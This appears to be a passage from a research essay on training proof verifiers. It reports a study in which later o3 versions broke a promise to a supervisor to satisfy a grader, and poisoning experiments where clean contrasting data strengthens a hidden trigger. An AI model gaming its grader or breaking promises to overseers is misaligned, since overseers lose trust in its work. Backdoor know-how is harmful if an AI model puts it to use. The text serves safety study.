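To reduce the overlap in errors, a developer could use verifiers built on different base models and trained on labels from different sources. To measure the overlap that remains, the developer could compare the share of planted faults that all the verifiers miss with the share expected if their errors were independent. Copies of one model trained in different orders would be easier to produce. They might make more varied mistakes than copies trained in the same order, but they would keep any blind spot that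 comes from the base model or the labels.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model that earns rewards from a grader may learn to predict the grader instead of doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

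The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents with opposite claims. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

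| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions also sided more with the grader on questions of coding style, averaged over 14 tests. When the documents set users against developers and didn't mention a grader, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests training made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to any claim in the documents. But the versions differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, so the comparison isn't evidence about the order of training tasks.

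The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

A verifier trained by reward is graded against its labels, so it can be rewarded for repeating the labeller's mistakes. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, all of them on proofs that omit a case. A verifier that judges every proof correctly will agree with only 98% of the labels. One that has learned to make the labeller's mistakes can agree with all of them and get more reward, even though it misjudges some proofs that omit a case.

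Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training may not break a bad habit in a model that correctly predicts its grader, because the model will score well in every setting. Varied training is the usual remedy because a shortcut that works in one setting often fails in another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

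If 1,000 updates cover one source of proofs, the verifier can practise a trick specific to that source in all 1,000. If they cover 20 sources equally, it can practise each such trick in only 50, but it can still practise predicting the labeller in all 1,000. Variety can still improve accuracy, as Yang and colleagues found, because sound reasoning also works across sources. The arithmetic suggests varying the labellers as well as the proofs, so that predicting any one labeller no longer works on every proof.

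Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to test for this. A developer would fine-tune two copies of a verifier on documents about its grader, one describing a grader that requires proofs to cover every case and one describing a grader that overlooks omissions. Both copies would get the same instructions about what counts as a valid proof. If they then gave different verdicts on the same proofs, the verdicts would depend on what the copies had learned about the grader and not just on the mathematics.

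### When clean data strengthens a bad example

Developers often check training data one batch at a time, but a batch can have a different effect when combined with the rest. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden response to a cue when the training data also includes clean, contrasting examples.

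Their simplest experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were images of 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, "7". When trained without clean images of 0 to 4, the network read 9.8% of other digits with the same patch as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, with the same number of training steps. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between patched and clean images of 0 to 4, not from the extra data.

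Clarke and colleagues propose that this happens because the poisoned images leave it unclear whether the label "7" comes from the patch or the shape of the digits. The clean images rule out the shape, so the network learns to respond to the patch. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, including one case in which a cue produced misaligned answers.

In a proof verifier, the cue could be one writer's distinctive layout, if that writer's faulty proofs had been mislabelled "correct". Training on those proofs alone might do little harm, but adding similar proofs with a different layout and accurate labels could teach the verifier to trust the first layout. An audit of the second batch would find no errors, and testing a verifier trained only on the first batch might not reveal the problem either, so the developer has to test the verifier after it has trained on both.

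Clean examples that contain the cue can have the opposite effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) took examples in which a cue appeared with an unwanted response and replaced up to half of those responses with clean ones. The cue then triggered the unwanted trait less in every setup. For the verifier, this means adding correctly labelled proofs, both sound and faulty, in the suspect layout. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising marks that identify the source of the data, but they did not test this.

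These experiments compared mixtures of training data but did not compare the order in which the data was presented. A curriculum that puts the contrasting examples in different stages could strengthen or weaken the effect. Stopping such a curriculum early can also change what a verifier learns from the data it has seen, because it may not have seen the contrasting examples yet.

### A test with shuffled orders

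Comparing one planned order with one shuffled order can show whether the plan helped, but a better test would also show where a blind spot comes from. One version would use four types of error: wrong steps, missing cases, misused theorems and false lemmas. Experts would label every training proof once, and those labels would never change. The test would compare five orders of the same proofs:

| Order | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Fourth stage |
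|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong steps | Missing cases | Misused theorems | False lemmas |
| B | Missing cases | Misused theorems | False lemmas | Wrong steps |
| C | Misused theorems | False lemmas | Wrong steps | Missing cases |
| D | False lemmas | Wrong steps | Missing cases | Misused theorems |
| E | All types shuffled together | All types | All types | All types |

Each type appears once in every position across the first four orders. Every stage has as many sound proofs as faulty ones, and all runs use the same starting model, number of updates and learning-rate schedule.

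Each order also needs several runs. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and the results ranged from a model that claimed human-like feelings to one that produced hyphenated nonsense. Those models chose their own rewards, which probably made them diverge more than verifiers trained on fixed labels would. With five runs per order and a standard deviation of four points between runs, the difference between two orders has a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a 10-point difference in misses, but not a 3-point one. Reporting every run would also help, since an average could hide one verifier with a severe blind spot among four sound ones.

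For the final test, experts would plant a single known fault in each of 1,600 sound proofs, 400 for each error type, and keep the originals. Some of the false lemmas should be stated without proof, like the placeholders behind some of LeanAgent's results. One writer should rewrite both versions of every proof so that style doesn't reveal which is faulty. A verifier that passes both versions has missed the fault, and one that rejects both may be responding only to the topic. Planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones, so the test should also include proofs in which experts found natural faults.

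| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every order misses the same type, and adding examples of it helps | Missing data |
| Every order misses the same type, and adding accurate examples doesn't help | A limit of the model or the training method |
| Runs of one order differ as much as runs of different orders | Chance |
| Verifiers often miss whichever type came first | Order, probably through forgetting |
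| Verifiers miss a type only when it follows one particular other type | Order, probably through an early shortcut |

The strongest evidence that training order matters would be if changing the order changed which errors verifiers miss. If verifiers trained in order A overlook wrong steps and those trained in order B overlook missing cases, even though both groups saw the same proofs and labels, then missing data can't be the cause. The shuffled verifiers should catch both types of error. If a short refresher on wrong steps also restores the order A verifiers' ability to catch them much faster than a new model could learn it, forgetting becomes the more likely mechanism.

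A second part of the test would allow self-labelling. Each verifier would train on the same expert-labelled proofs in its assigned order, then label the same set of new proofs for its successor, so the successors would train on different labels. The developer could check whether these labels cause a blind spot by shuffling all the labelled proofs from one order and training a fresh model on them. If the fresh model has the same blind spot, the first verifier's training order caused it through the labels, and experts would have to relabel the proofs because reshuffling them wouldn't fix it.
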